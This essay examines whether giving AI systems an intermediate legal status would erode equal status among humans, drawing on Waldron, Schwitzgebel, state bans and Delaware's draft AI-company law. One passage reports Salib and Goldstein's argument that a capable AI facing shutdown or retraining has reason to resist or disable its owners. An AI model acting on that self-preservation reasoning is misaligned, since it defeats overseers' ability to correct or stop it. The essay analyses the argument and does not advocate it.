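# Would an intermediate legal status for AI systems erode equal status for humans?

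## What do equal status and intermediate status mean?

Western legal systems divide the world, roughly, into those who can hold rights and the things they can own. AI systems today count as things, which a company can own, rent out and delete when it likes. Some lawyers and philosophers propose moving certain AI systems to an intermediate status, a legal position above property and below full membership of a society, with some but not all of a full member's rights. Critics fear that this would damage the rule that every human being has equal status, whatever their abilities, wealth or birth. Others expect it to leave that rule unharmed, or even to strengthen it.

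An AI agent, a program that pursues goals for days or weeks with little supervision, might run a translation business. It would sign its own contracts, keep its fees in its own bank account and sue clients who refused to pay. It would have no vote, and a public authority could switch it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend the commercial part of this arrangement. They would let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as companies already do, because they think regular trade would give humans and machines a reason not to fight.

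The question is whether this agent's legal position changes how the people around it stand towards one another. Its client owes money to something that is not human, and a court will make him pay. A human translator in the same town competes with it for work. The firm that built it may or may not have some control over its bank account. A man with dementia, who could not manage the contracts that the agent handles easily, is subject to the same courts.

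### Persons, things and bundles of rights

In law, a legal person is any entity that can hold legal rights or duties. The term is technical and is not a form of praise. Human beings are natural persons, while companies, states and similar bodies are juristic persons. A thing, in law, is anything that someone can own.

Many jurists have held that everything is either a person or a thing, and that nothing is both. Kurki (2023) argues in *Legal Personhood* that this division is too simple. Medieval England and Sweden stripped outlaws of their rights, but nobody could own an outlaw. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War were property and could not make enforceable contracts, but courts could convict them of crimes, and they could appeal. Kurki therefore treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties, some of which a legal system can assign without the others. Some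 require no ability, so a baby can own a house and sue through a representative. Others, such as making contracts or answering for one's own wrongs, require an agent who understands them.

| | Infant | Adult citizen | Dog | The AI translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection of life and liberty | yes | yes | no, only welfare rules | limited: an authority may switch it off |
| Can own property | yes | yes | no | yes |
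| Someone else can own it | no | no | yes | depends on the law |
| Can be a party to a lawsuit | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Makes its own contracts | no | yes | no | yes |
| Votes | no | yes | no | no |

Voting is a right of citizenship and is not on Kurki's list, but it is relevant here because neither the infant nor the agent has the vote. The agent can do something in law that the infant cannot, yet few people would conclude that the infant has the same rank as the agent, let alone a lower one, so we cannot determine rank by counting rights.

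The off-switch is no better as a test. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that a state creates companies and can dissolve them, but only recognises natural persons and cannot end their legal existence. If the translator holds its rights as a company does, the state already has a kind of off-switch, though ending the translator's legal existence need not stop any software. If the translator were a natural person, the state would need a justification each time it used a switch. Even then, Alexander and Simon think a switch would usually be lawful, provided that it pauses and stores the system instead of destroying it. They compare such a pause with quarantine and pre-trial detention, which states impose on humans with full status.

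### One high rank for everybody

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a way to think about rank without adding up rights. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, Waldron (2009) argues that modern societies raised everyone to a high rank rather than abolishing rank. He draws on the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared a modern society to a caste society in which everyone belongs to the same high caste.

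One of Waldron's examples shows the change. In 1606 officers in London stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, over an alleged debt of a thousand pounds, and held her for seven or eight days until she paid. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful and punished the creditor and the officers. It cited her dignity as a peeress and a presumption that a countess must own enough land for creditors to seize instead. Commoners had no such protection then, but today a creditor may not have anyone seized for a debt, even a debtor who owns nothing.

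Equal status in this sense is a rule about rank, and it leaves room for very unequal incomes. A cleaner and a billionaire have equal status if the same courts hear them both, the police need the same grounds to search their homes, and each has one vote. Waldron illustrates this with the proverb that an Englishman's home is his castle, which holds however modest the home. Money still matters in practice because it buys better lawyers, and Waldron concedes that equality before the law is "somewhat fictitious". A society can fall short of the rule and still be committed to it, but it can also lose that commitment. The political scientist Joshua Foa Dienstag argues in *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality* that human equality is an incomplete political achievement rather than a fact of biology, and that people have to maintain it.

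### Kinds and conditions

Children, prisoners and bankrupts have different rights from most adults, which seems to conflict with the idea that everyone holds one status. Waldron answers this objection by distinguishing two kinds of legal status.

He calls the first condition-status, which attaches to a situation that anyone might enter. A bankrupt, for example, loses certain powers over money because creditors need an orderly process. Being a minor is another example, since every adult was once one. Neither status indicates what sort of being the person is.

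Sortal-status, by contrast, marks a kind of person. Waldron's examples from the bottom of the scale are slavery and villeinage, the hereditary bondage of medieval peasants. Nobility was at the top. Apartheid South Africa sorted people in the same way by race. Such a status was meant to fix a person's position for life, whatever they did, though masters did sometimes free slaves, so the distinction is less clean in practice. For Waldron, the principle of human dignity means that human persons do not come in different kinds.

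Foreigners are harder to classify. A guest worker is a foreigner admitted to work for a limited time, usually tied to one employer or sector and without a claim to citizenship. A denizen is a long-term resident who has most civil and social rights but lacks full citizenship and usually can't vote in national elections. Waldron lists being an alien among the conditions, which is formally correct, since most guest workers are full citizens of another country. But a condition that lasts a lifetime or passes to a person's children starts to resemble a kind.

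An intermediate status for AI would be a sortal-status. The translator would have fewer rights because of what it is, not because of bad luck or a condition it could leave by growing up or paying off its debts. This does not on its face break the single-status rule, since Waldron limits his claim to human persons and allows in a note that companies may come in several kinds. Still, the law would again contain a lower tier of beings who are subordinate because of their kind, with humans above them as full members. Lawyers spent a long time removing that pattern from the law of human persons, and much depends on whether it would stay confined to AI systems.

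### How equality above could wear away

A lower tier could erode equality among those above it by three routes, and each calls for different evidence.

Downward spread happens when treatment or reasoning meant for the lower tier comes to apply to members of the upper tier. If a court grants the translator its rights because it passes a test of planning and understanding, someone may then ask how the man with dementia would score. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel, in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, considers this fear justified, though answerable, and traces the main danger to arguments that base an AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, object similarly to grading minds by their degree of sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), because nothing in principle would stop the same grading among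 humans. Treatment can spread too. An authority that has a quick procedure for freezing an agent's account may find it convenient to use on human debtors. Evidence of downward spread has to show that the treatment moved from agents to humans. Similarity between the two procedures is not enough, because human debtors may have faced something similar all along.

Upward spread means that the lower tier gains rights until it approaches or reaches full membership. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that AI systems with even partial rights could sway elections and gather great wealth if there were enough of them. This is an odd sort of erosion because no human drops below another, but each human vote counts for less as the number of voters grows. If the new voters have a just claim to vote, the loss is like the one men suffered when women gained the vote, and few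 people now regret that change. Upward spread threatens equality mainly if their claim is unjustified or someone else controls their votes.

That last possibility is an example of owner advantage, in which those who control the lower tier gain wealth or power over other members of the upper tier. This directly harms equality between humans. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. After a crash, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, though the car owns nothing. If that argument succeeded, an injured pedestrian would win a judgment against the car but could not collect from it or from the people who profit from it. The manufacturer's wealth alone does not violate equal status, but a manufacturer that no longer has to answer in court for the harm its products do has something close to the countess's privilege.

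There are also two hopes that run contrary to these routes. The more modest is containment, in which a lower tier persists for a long time and none of the three routes changes the equality of those above it. The more ambitious is that a lower tier would strengthen that equality. Waldron observes that in the traditional ranking of creation, from stones and plants up through beasts and humans to the angels, everything within a rank is equal, and that this mattered greatly to theories of human equality such as John Locke's. Humans were equals partly because they all stood above the animals, and a class of machines below humanity might revive that sense of common rank. Unlike containment, however, this would give people a reason to keep the machines in the lower tier, because their sense of equality would depend on it.

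### Erosion compared with what?

When critics object that rights for AI would make dangerous systems more difficult to turn off, Alexander and Simon ask what baseline they are comparing against. A claim that an intermediate status would erode equal status also needs a baseline, and there are at least three possible ones.

The first baseline is present law, under which AI systems are property. Salib and Goldstein note that the leaders of the companies that own these systems make essentially all decisions about them. Owner advantage already exists under this law, since an owner can take everything an agent earns. An intermediate status would reduce that advantage if the translator really controlled its own account. If its maker controlled the account in practice, the maker would keep the income and also gain protection from lawsuits. Compared with property status, the same statute could therefore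 help or harm human equality, depending on who controls the account.

Property could also create a lower tier, because a being's legal status can differ widely from its moral status, which is the degree to which its interests count for its own sake. A company has extensive legal rights, though few people think it matters for its own sake. Almost everyone agrees that pigs can suffer, yet the law treats them as livestock. If some AI systems turn out to be minds with moral status, leaving them as property would put them in a very low tier, so refusing an intermediate status would not keep the law free of tiers. Schwitzgebel calls treating them this way the moral equivalent of slavery and murder, perhaps on a massive scale. Habits formed by owning minds could also spread to humans, just as habits formed by supervising them could. If no AI system is a mind, property creates no such tier, and the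 intermediate status looks much worse by comparison. The choice of legal status therefore depends partly on whether any AI systems are minds with moral status, which remains unsettled.

The second baseline is full rights, which would remove the lower tier but could sacrifice humans for AI systems that are not persons. In Schwitzgebel's example, a group of AI systems has a 15% chance of being persons and an 85% chance of being ordinary artefacts. A rescuer who treats them as full equals must save two of them over one human. The systems would also need a path to citizenship and the vote. Compared with full rights, an intermediate status seems to protect humans, but if the AI systems are persons, it would make them second-class citizens.

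Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that future AI systems could be persons, though they do not think today's are. They tentatively favour recognising such persons while rethinking what humans and machines would owe each other, because the two differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. On that view, a different set of rights need not be a lower one. The idea is attractive, but American states once defended racial segregation as "separate but equal", so anyone who makes the claim for AI has to defend it right by right. A difference in needs readily explains withholding medical care from software, but it does not readily explain withholding the vote.

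The third baseline is to build no AI systems whose personhood is open to dispute, as Schwitzgebel advises. Alexander and Simon take no side on whether to build them, but allow that a ban may be the better plan and offer their legal scheme as the fallback. Compared with this baseline, any intermediate status adds risk because it introduces a lower tier where none would exist. But a ban is an alternative only while developers everywhere refrain from building these systems. Once one developer has built one, lawmakers must choose between treating it as property, giving it full rights and giving it something in between.

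## What intermediate statuses have been proposed for AI, and what does the law allow?

An intermediate legal status could take very different forms. One design would protect an AI system from mistreatment but leave it without assets, while another would let it run a business that its owner could close at any time. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor link the difference to the comparison a lawyer starts from. If AI systems resemble children, the law would protect them from harm and might grant them some benefits, but would not let them sign contracts on their own. If they resemble companies, they could sign contracts and sue but would have few other protections.

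The table lists the main designs and includes property and full rights for comparison. Its last column is relevant to owner advantage, which depends largely on who ends up with the money.

| Design | What the AI system gets | What it does not get | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property (no rights) | nothing | any right | its owner |
| Animal-like rights | protection from abuse and from deletion without good reason | liberty, property, the vote | its owner |
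| Digital peculium | a fund to trade with | ownership of the fund | the system from day to day, its owner in the end |
| AI-run company | the job of managing a company that can own things and sue | rights of its own | the company, whose owner can take the profits |
| Partial legal capacity | capacity to act in law for listed purposes | capacity for any other purpose | depends on the list |
| Unbundled personhood | whichever rights and duties solve a particular problem | the rest, for example the vote | depends on the bundle |
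| Private-law rights | contracts, property, lawsuits | the vote and other rights outside private law | the system |
| Credence-weighted rights | a share of each right, equal to the chance that it is a person | the remaining share | the system, after a heavy tax |
| Patchy rights | some rights in full, such as free speech | other rights entirely, such as the vote | perhaps the system, up to a cap |
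| Full rights | everything an adult citizen has | nothing | the system |

### Rights for a system that may be a person

Schwitzgebel starts from doubt about what the system is. Besides no rights and full rights, he considers three compromises: animal-like, credence-weighted and patchy rights.

Animal-like rights would follow the law on vertebrates. In California, wrongly killing a dog can lead to jail, and laboratories may kill vertebrates only with oversight and a justification. Under a similar law, the AI translator's owner could not abuse it for fun or delete it without a good reason, but could still own it and put it to work. Humans would give up very little, because they could override the AI system's interests whenever protecting them became expensive.

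Credence-weighted rights would scale with the probability that the system is a person. Schwitzgebel imagines a system called Billy that we have good reason to think has a 15% chance of being a person. Billy's vote would count for 15% of a citizen's, and he might pay an 85% tax on his income. A rescuer would save seven Billies over one human, since seven times 0.15 is slightly more than one, but would save one human over six Billies. Some rights, such as the right to reproduce, cannot be divided, so the Billies might enter a lottery for them.

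The scheme fails when applied to penalties because a customer can profit from cheating Billy even if caught. Suppose a customer cheats Billy out of $1,000, and the penalty for cheating a human out of that sum is $2,000. At 15% of that penalty, the customer pays $300 and keeps $700. The full penalty would have to be about 6.7 times the sum taken (1 ÷ 0.15) for the reduced penalty to cancel the gain, and higher if some cheats escape. A legislature could fix this by protecting Billy's money as fully as anyone else's, but it would then have abandoned percentages for that right.

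That fix leads towards patchy rights, which are complete in some areas and absent in others. Schwitzgebel thinks a legislature could more easily defend withholding reproduction and the vote than withholding speech, travel or protection from robbery and murder, because AI systems that could reproduce cheaply and vote could have huge political effects. Officials could pause or modify an AI system more readily than they could detain a human, but only through an official process. Property is the hardest case. In a society based on property, a being that owns nothing depends on the goodwill of others, and that dependence can become slavery. But unlimited wealth could bring enormous power, so he suggests capping wealth at a generous middle-class level.

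Of the three compromises, patchy rights come closest to the position of a denizen. Schwitzgebel thinks they might be the best option once such systems exist.

### Rights for a system that can bargain

Salib and Goldstein argue for commercial rights because of what a capable AI system would do without them, so their argument does not depend on whether Billy is a person.

A company that owns an AI system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's, since a more obedient replacement would be worth more. A system that can plan ahead will expect this and has reason to resist. In one model, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from peace. Threatening the system with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

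Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AI systems a right not to be switched off arbitrarily. They argue that humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as systems became more capable, and that it makes one side better off only by making the other worse off. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. Humans might offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and a long series of such deals would be worth more to each side than a single victory over the other. These deals are worthless to a system that cannot keep what it earns, so the right to contract requires the right to own property.

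This argument is in tension with Schwitzgebel's compromises. An 85% tax or a strict cap on wealth would limit the system's power over humans, but would also reduce what it would lose by breaking the peace. The argument also depends on humans continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, even a system that is better than humans at every task gains by leaving the less valuable tasks to them.

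An older device, the Roman *peculium*, would let an AI system trade without owning property. The peculium was a fund that a master set aside for a slave to do business with, though the master legally owned it. Creditors could normally sue the master only up to the value of the fund, plus whatever the slave's dealings had added to the master's own estate. Some slaves used the money to buy their freedom. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital peculium, in which an AI system's owner would put up a fund to cover the system's dealings. Customers would know how much they could recover, and the owner's other wealth would be safe. This would be a useful way to organise trade, but it would mainly benefit the owner, just as the Roman version served slaveholders.

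German civil law offers another model, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* or partial legal capacity, which lets an entity count in law for some purposes only. For example, a child can inherit from a father who died before it was born, though it was not yet a legal person at his death. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, argues that this could work for AI, provided that lawyers accept Kurki's bundle view of personhood. She also discusses the danger that comparing AI systems with animals or companies suggests a single ranking of entities by their similarity to humans. A legislature can avoid this ranking by granting a capacity because the task requires it, without taking a view on how human the system is.

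In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go furthest in treating legal personhood as a bundle of separable rights and duties. They imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no human to sue, so they propose making the system itself answerable. A court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software, and it could face sanctions without having a vote. They take the idea from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owner is out of reach.

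### Is there room between the two kinds of person?

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, interpret the ship example differently. They describe a lawsuit against a ship or a cargo as a way of reaching absent owners. The United States sued 422 casks of wine in 1828, but the casks gained no rights. They think that most supposed cases between person and thing can be explained this way, and that the rest are exceptions that confirm the general rule that an entity is one or the other. They quote a New York judge's remark, from a 2015 case about chimpanzees, that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood".

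Their main claim is that legal persons fall into two mutually exclusive categories: fictional persons, such as companies, and natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are.

This argument excludes a third basis for personhood, but it leaves open how many rights a natural or fictional person must have. Companies have gained rights over time, and some rights of natural persons, such as those of citizenship, can depend on a legal act. Two intermediate statuses therefore remain possible. An AI system could be a fictional person with commercial powers, or a natural person without citizenship. The second allows less choice over which rights to grant because, as Alexander and colleagues note, recognition as a natural person automatically brings basic rights under international law, including life, due process and freedom from slavery.

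The legal category given to an AI system may matter more for human equality than the number of rights it has. As a fictional person, it would be classed with companies, outside the rank that humans share. If it became a natural person with permanently fewer rights, the law would again contain two kinds of natural person, which is much closer to what Waldron's principle forbids among humans.

Leibo and colleagues would reject the choice. They regard the line between natural and legal persons as a relic because, in their view, communities confer all personhood, including that of humans, for practical reasons. This makes new statuses easier to design, but it also removes a safeguard. If human status rests only on what a community finds useful, the theory gives no reason why a community could not also split up a human's bundle of rights and responsibilities. Alexander and colleagues answer this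 by holding that the law does not create a human being's status and cannot abolish it.

### The case for keeping AI as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects all of these designs. In a 2010 essay with the deliberately harsh title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as tools they own. She was not defending the ownership of persons. People decide what a robot is for, so in her view they can and should build machines with no claims on anyone, and the owner should answer for what the machine does. She also argued that treating machines as people dehumanises actual people and leads to poor decisions about resources and responsibility. In later work with two lawyers, she warned that legal personhood for machines would help humans escape liability.

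The main appeal of her position is that it would prevent a lower tier of minds from arising. But it works only if builders can tell which systems would have no claims, and refuse to build the others.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarises a dispute between two American law professors. Shawn Bayern showed in 2016 that a software system could in theory set up a limited liability company under American law, because the rules do not explicitly require a human. Lynn LoPucki replied that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would undermine democratic control. As a compromise, Brensing proposes placing an AI-run operating company inside a human-controlled holding company, so that humans stay liable and can reverse the arrangement.

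The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the debate to a wider audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he compared AI systems to immigrants. He said they would travel at the speed of light without needing visas, take jobs, and change the culture, and that their political loyalties might lie with a foreign company or government. The comparison leaves out an important difference for equality, which is that a human immigrant is already a natural person, usually with citizenship somewhere, while an AI system arrives as somebody's property.

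Harari also called for a global ban on legal personhood for AI. The newsletter Future of Citizenship, in *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, agreed that AI fits badly into corporate personhood, which exists to spread risk across groups of humans, but objected that he offered no alternative. The law traces harm by an object back to a human, such as the owner of a bale of hay that falls on a passer-by, and this works poorly when the object makes its own decisions. A ban would not make such systems less autonomous. This is a fair criticism of a ban on its own, but a legislature could also make owners strictly liable, so that they pay whether or not they were at fault. It would still need a way to handle systems without an owner.

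### The law in December 2026

AI systems are still objects in law. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that this was true in every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter. Courts and patent offices in several countries have refused to accept an AI system as an inventor. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to be slow to grant personhood without legislation.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, so that they could pay for damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament saw no need to give such technologies legal personality. Mocanu recounts that the objections were largely practical: a robot would need assets to pay damages, and lawmakers would first have to settle how it could own them and act in law. She was not convinced by these objections, because victims may be unable to find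 the responsible human in a long production chain. The EU's AI Act of 2024 nevertheless treats AI as a tool under human control.

Several American states have gone further and closed the question by statute. AI Frontiers (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, counts bills in twelve states since 2022, of which four have become law:

- Idaho acted in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its law also excludes animals, environmental entities and inanimate objects, and the public debate was mostly about those.
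- North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.
- Tennessee's ban became law in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, a page that tracks the bill, the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The Tennessee House approved it by 93 votes to 2.

The sponsors' reasons vary. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026), which announces Tennessee's bill, mentions robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsors Ohio's bill, appeals to the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and has said that a talking donkey would still not be human. This argument bases equal status on the kind of being someone is, which has the advantage of protecting the man with dementia whatever his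 abilities. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, has a more practical aim. Her planned bill, which James (2026) describes in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, would also stop people from using AI to escape criminal liability.

Recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property and holding corporate office. They would also declare AI systems non-sentient, though a legislature has no means of knowing this. An AI Frontiers article argues that the enacted bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose, but that they do stop judges from recognising any. The article accepts that rights could help an AI system gather wealth or let one company deploy huge numbers of AI voters. It favours narrow laws against those dangers, such as a ban on AI voting, because a general ban also excludes limited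 statuses that might make an AI system answerable for harm.

The enacted bans also do not address whether an AI system can run a company. An AI agent called Luna already manages a shop in San Francisco, setting prices and hiring staff, as Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Delaware, where almost 2.3 million businesses are registered, may create a legal form for such arrangements. Delaware News, the state's news service, reports that legislators asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company under current state rules, according to Government Technology.

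The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage and which could sue and be sued in its own name. Each company would have a single owner, which would have to be a Delaware entity during the 30-month trial. The company could not engage in banking, and it could trade only with organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals.

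The AI agent would gain almost nothing from this law. The draft counts it as a "person" only in its role as manager. The owner could retrain it, and could take profits out of the company as long as enough capital remained. The rights belong to the company, so the arrangement closely resembles the peculium.

The rules about debt determine whether this arrangement would favour the owner. The owner would not be liable for the company's debts, except in cases such as fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the company's stated purpose. In return, the owner would have to keep the company adequately funded, and creditors could enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty could undo much of the protection, because a large judgment against the company would leave it short of capital and the owner would have to make up the difference. If courts read the duty more narrowly, the owner would keep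 the profits from the agent's work while others bore part of the losses.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan as a way to bring autonomous trade under supervision before it moves offshore. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. The Secretary of State could suspend a test or dissolve an AIC on reasonable suspicion that its owner was breaking the rules or harming the state's interests. The only appeal would be to a committee that she chairs, with no judicial review.

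On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, as TechSpot reported in *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. If it passes, the public may learn little about individual tests, because the draft exempts participants' submissions from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. But the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

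## Does ranking minds by their capacities undermine human equality?

In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, probably written in 1854, Abraham Lincoln argued that the reasons a slaveholder might give for owning another man would also let somebody else own the slaveholder. If the reason is colour, the first man he meets with fairer skin may enslave him. If it is intellect, the first man he meets who is cleverer may do so. If it is interest, anyone who would profit from enslaving him may do so.

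Supporters of an intermediate status for AI are not defending slavery, but they face a version of the same problem. They need a reason why the AI translator should rank below its client, and most of the familiar reasons concern how well it can think, how far it is aware of itself and whether it can feel. In steps, the worry is this:

1. An intermediate status for AI needs a criterion that puts AI systems above property and below humans.
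2. The plausible criteria are reason, self-awareness and sentience, all of which come in degrees.
3. Humans have these capacities to different degrees.
4. If having less of a capacity justifies a lower rank for an AI system, it also justifies a lower rank for a human who has less of it than other humans.
5. So the criterion that places AI systems below humans can place some humans below others.

Many philosophers who reject the conclusion reject step 4, the move from AI systems to humans. Lincoln's slaveholder could not do so, because his rule was purely comparative and gave a man the right to own anyone with less intellect. He could have switched to a rule that everyone with enough intellect is free. Aristotle used roughly this kind of rule to defend slavery. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts his view that some humans were natural slaves because they lacked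 the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight. Such a threshold would protect the slaveholder from cleverer men, but not the people he placed below it.

Anyone who wants AI to stay in the lower tier also has a reason not to rank minds by intellect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that AI systems approach or exceed human capabilities in a growing range of activities, so such a ranking might soon put humans at the bottom.

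### One threshold or two?

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version of the cut-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He based human equality on two capacities: a sense of justice, which lets people understand and follow fair rules, and a conception of the good, which lets them form, revise and pursue their own idea of a worthwhile life. People differ in both, but Rawls treated them as a range property, meaning that everyone whose capacities fall within a certain range has the property equally. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote his illustration of a circle, in which some points lie closer to the edge than others but all are equally inside.

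Suppose that a test could score these capacities on a single scale. No such test exists, and the scores here are invented.

| | Score | One threshold, at 40 | Second threshold at 90 | Second threshold at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI system | 150 | full rank | higher rank | higher rank |
| Gifted judge | 95 | full rank | higher rank | full rank |
| Cleaner | 60 | full rank | full rank | full rank |
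| The AI translator | 35 | below | below | below |
| Man with severe dementia | 30 | below | below | below |

With a single threshold at 40 points, the judge and the cleaner have equal status even though the judge scores 35 points higher. The translator, which scores 25 points less than the cleaner, ranks lower because it falls below the threshold. A range property blocks step 4 in this way, since no human who scores more than 40 ranks below any other. But the man with dementia also scores below the threshold, and any intermediate status that the law created for beings below it would seem to fit him too.

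Now someone proposes a second threshold for exceptional minds. If it lies at 90, the judge and the future AI system both rank above the cleaner, so even the humans above the first threshold are no longer equals. If it lies at 120, no human reaches it, so the judge and the cleaner remain equals but both rank below the AI system.

To resist either proposal, a defender of the single threshold has to explain why points matter so much at 40 and not at all above it. A being at the threshold can lose its rank by losing a few points, but it can't rise in rank by gaining any number of them. According to Gray's *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020), the philosopher Stan Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously.

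*What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson, 1999) makes a similar objection using height. If height determined moral status and everyone over six feet were a first-class citizen, it would be unclear why someone seven feet tall should not outrank someone who barely qualifies. Arneson thinks that Rawls chose roughly the right capacities but never specified the threshold and gave no plausible reason for ignoring differences above it. Philosophers call this second problem the variations objection. *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris, 2023) points out that simply declaring that only the threshold matters does not answer the objection, because one can still ask why.

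A separate difficulty is justifying where the line goes. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a 2025 paper, argues that thresholds of moral status are arbitrary, meaning that nobody can justify putting one at 5 on a scale instead of 4 or 6. Defenders of thresholds usually say that the line is vague, as many useful distinctions are. But vagueness is a different problem, in which some cases remain unclear even when we know all the facts. The paper also concludes that we cannot do without thresholds. Because they are arbitrary, crossing one should make only a moderate difference, and any large gap in status between two beings must come mainly from how far apart they are on the scale.

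However, if distance on the scale puts humans far above animals, it seems that it should also put the judge above the cleaner. The paper accepts this and argues that nobody can consistently believe both that persons are equal and that they rank far above animals. It keeps the first belief and rejects the second. The same reasoning suggests that a tier for AI based on capacities could be at most slightly below the human one.

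### The humans below the line

McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, doubts that any morally important difference separates all humans from all animals. A threshold of mental capacity low enough to include very young children would probably include chimpanzees, while one high enough to exclude every animal would also exclude young children and adults whose mental development stopped at a similar level.

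Defenders of a threshold can include some of the humans who seem to fall below it. Rawls required only the capacity for the two moral powers, and a child has that capacity before she can exercise the powers. McMahan suggests that a status can outlast the abilities it was based on, partly because we seem able to wrong the dead, and this would include the man with dementia. Neither argument covers someone so severely impaired from the start that she never had these abilities and could not develop them.

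McMahan then sketches a scheme with two thresholds, which creates an intermediate moral status. Below the lower threshold, we may weigh beings' interests against one another and sacrifice one being for a greater benefit to others. Above the upper threshold, everyone has the same very strong protection. In between, protection grows with psychological capacity, so a child becomes an equal gradually. But this middle tier includes very young children, many people with severe cognitive impairments, and some of the higher animals, and the scheme permits sacrificing them to prevent a large enough harm to others. McMahan offers it as an attempt to save as much equality as the facts about capacities allow. He was not writing about AI, but an intermediate status for AI based on the same scale would also include some humans.

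Ian Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, defends range properties by asking what respect for people requires. On his view, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also draw on, we respect people by treating them as opaque: we attend to their outward features as agents and do not measure the capacities underlying those features. An employer may test which applicant writes better, but a polling clerk who tested voters' powers of reasoning would insult them, even if they all passed. Carter adds that society constructs a person's status and ought to base it on the range property rather than the varying abilities underlying it. Public institutions therefore have a reason to ignore the difference between the judge's and the cleaner's scores.

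This is a good answer to Arneson, because it accepts that people differ above the line and explains why those differences should not count. It helps the man with dementia less, since somebody has to examine his abilities to decide that he falls below the line. It also fits AI badly, because whoever grants a legal status based on capacities has to examine the candidates, and has to keep examining them if the law has several grades.

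### Could anything outrank a person?

Philosophers have debated the second threshold at length, mostly in connection with "post-persons", future beings enhanced to have mental capacities far above ours. AI systems might reach the same level in a different way. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill five sheep. Most people would divert it. If humans' superior capacities justify this, a being with capacities far above ours might be justified in diverting a trolley towards five humans to save one of its own kind.

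Allen Buchanan sees little reason to believe in a rank above that of persons. He bases moral status on the capacity to give reasons to others and respond to theirs. Anyone with this capacity is entitled to have others reason with them instead of manipulating them, and being better at reasoning does not entitle anyone to more. Ordinary humans would therefore keep their moral status if enhanced beings existed, but they might still lose rights. Gray reports that Buchanan compares this to card games. People who can only play Go Fish can't contribute to a game of bridge, so the bridge players may leave them out. Enhanced beings might likewise develop a political life too complicated for ordinary humans, and exclude them from it or supervise them for their own protection. On this account, humans could keep equal moral status while holding something like the position of a denizen.

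Nicholas Agar believes that there could be "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. We sacrifice rocks before animals and animals before persons, and he doubts that the series stops with us. He thinks we would be unable to understand what gave post-persons their higher status. He expects their creation to be bad for ordinary humans, who would become the worse-off class, and concludes that we should not create them. Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias towards his own kind, arguing that humans would have no moral objection if post-persons sacrificed them only when morality required it.

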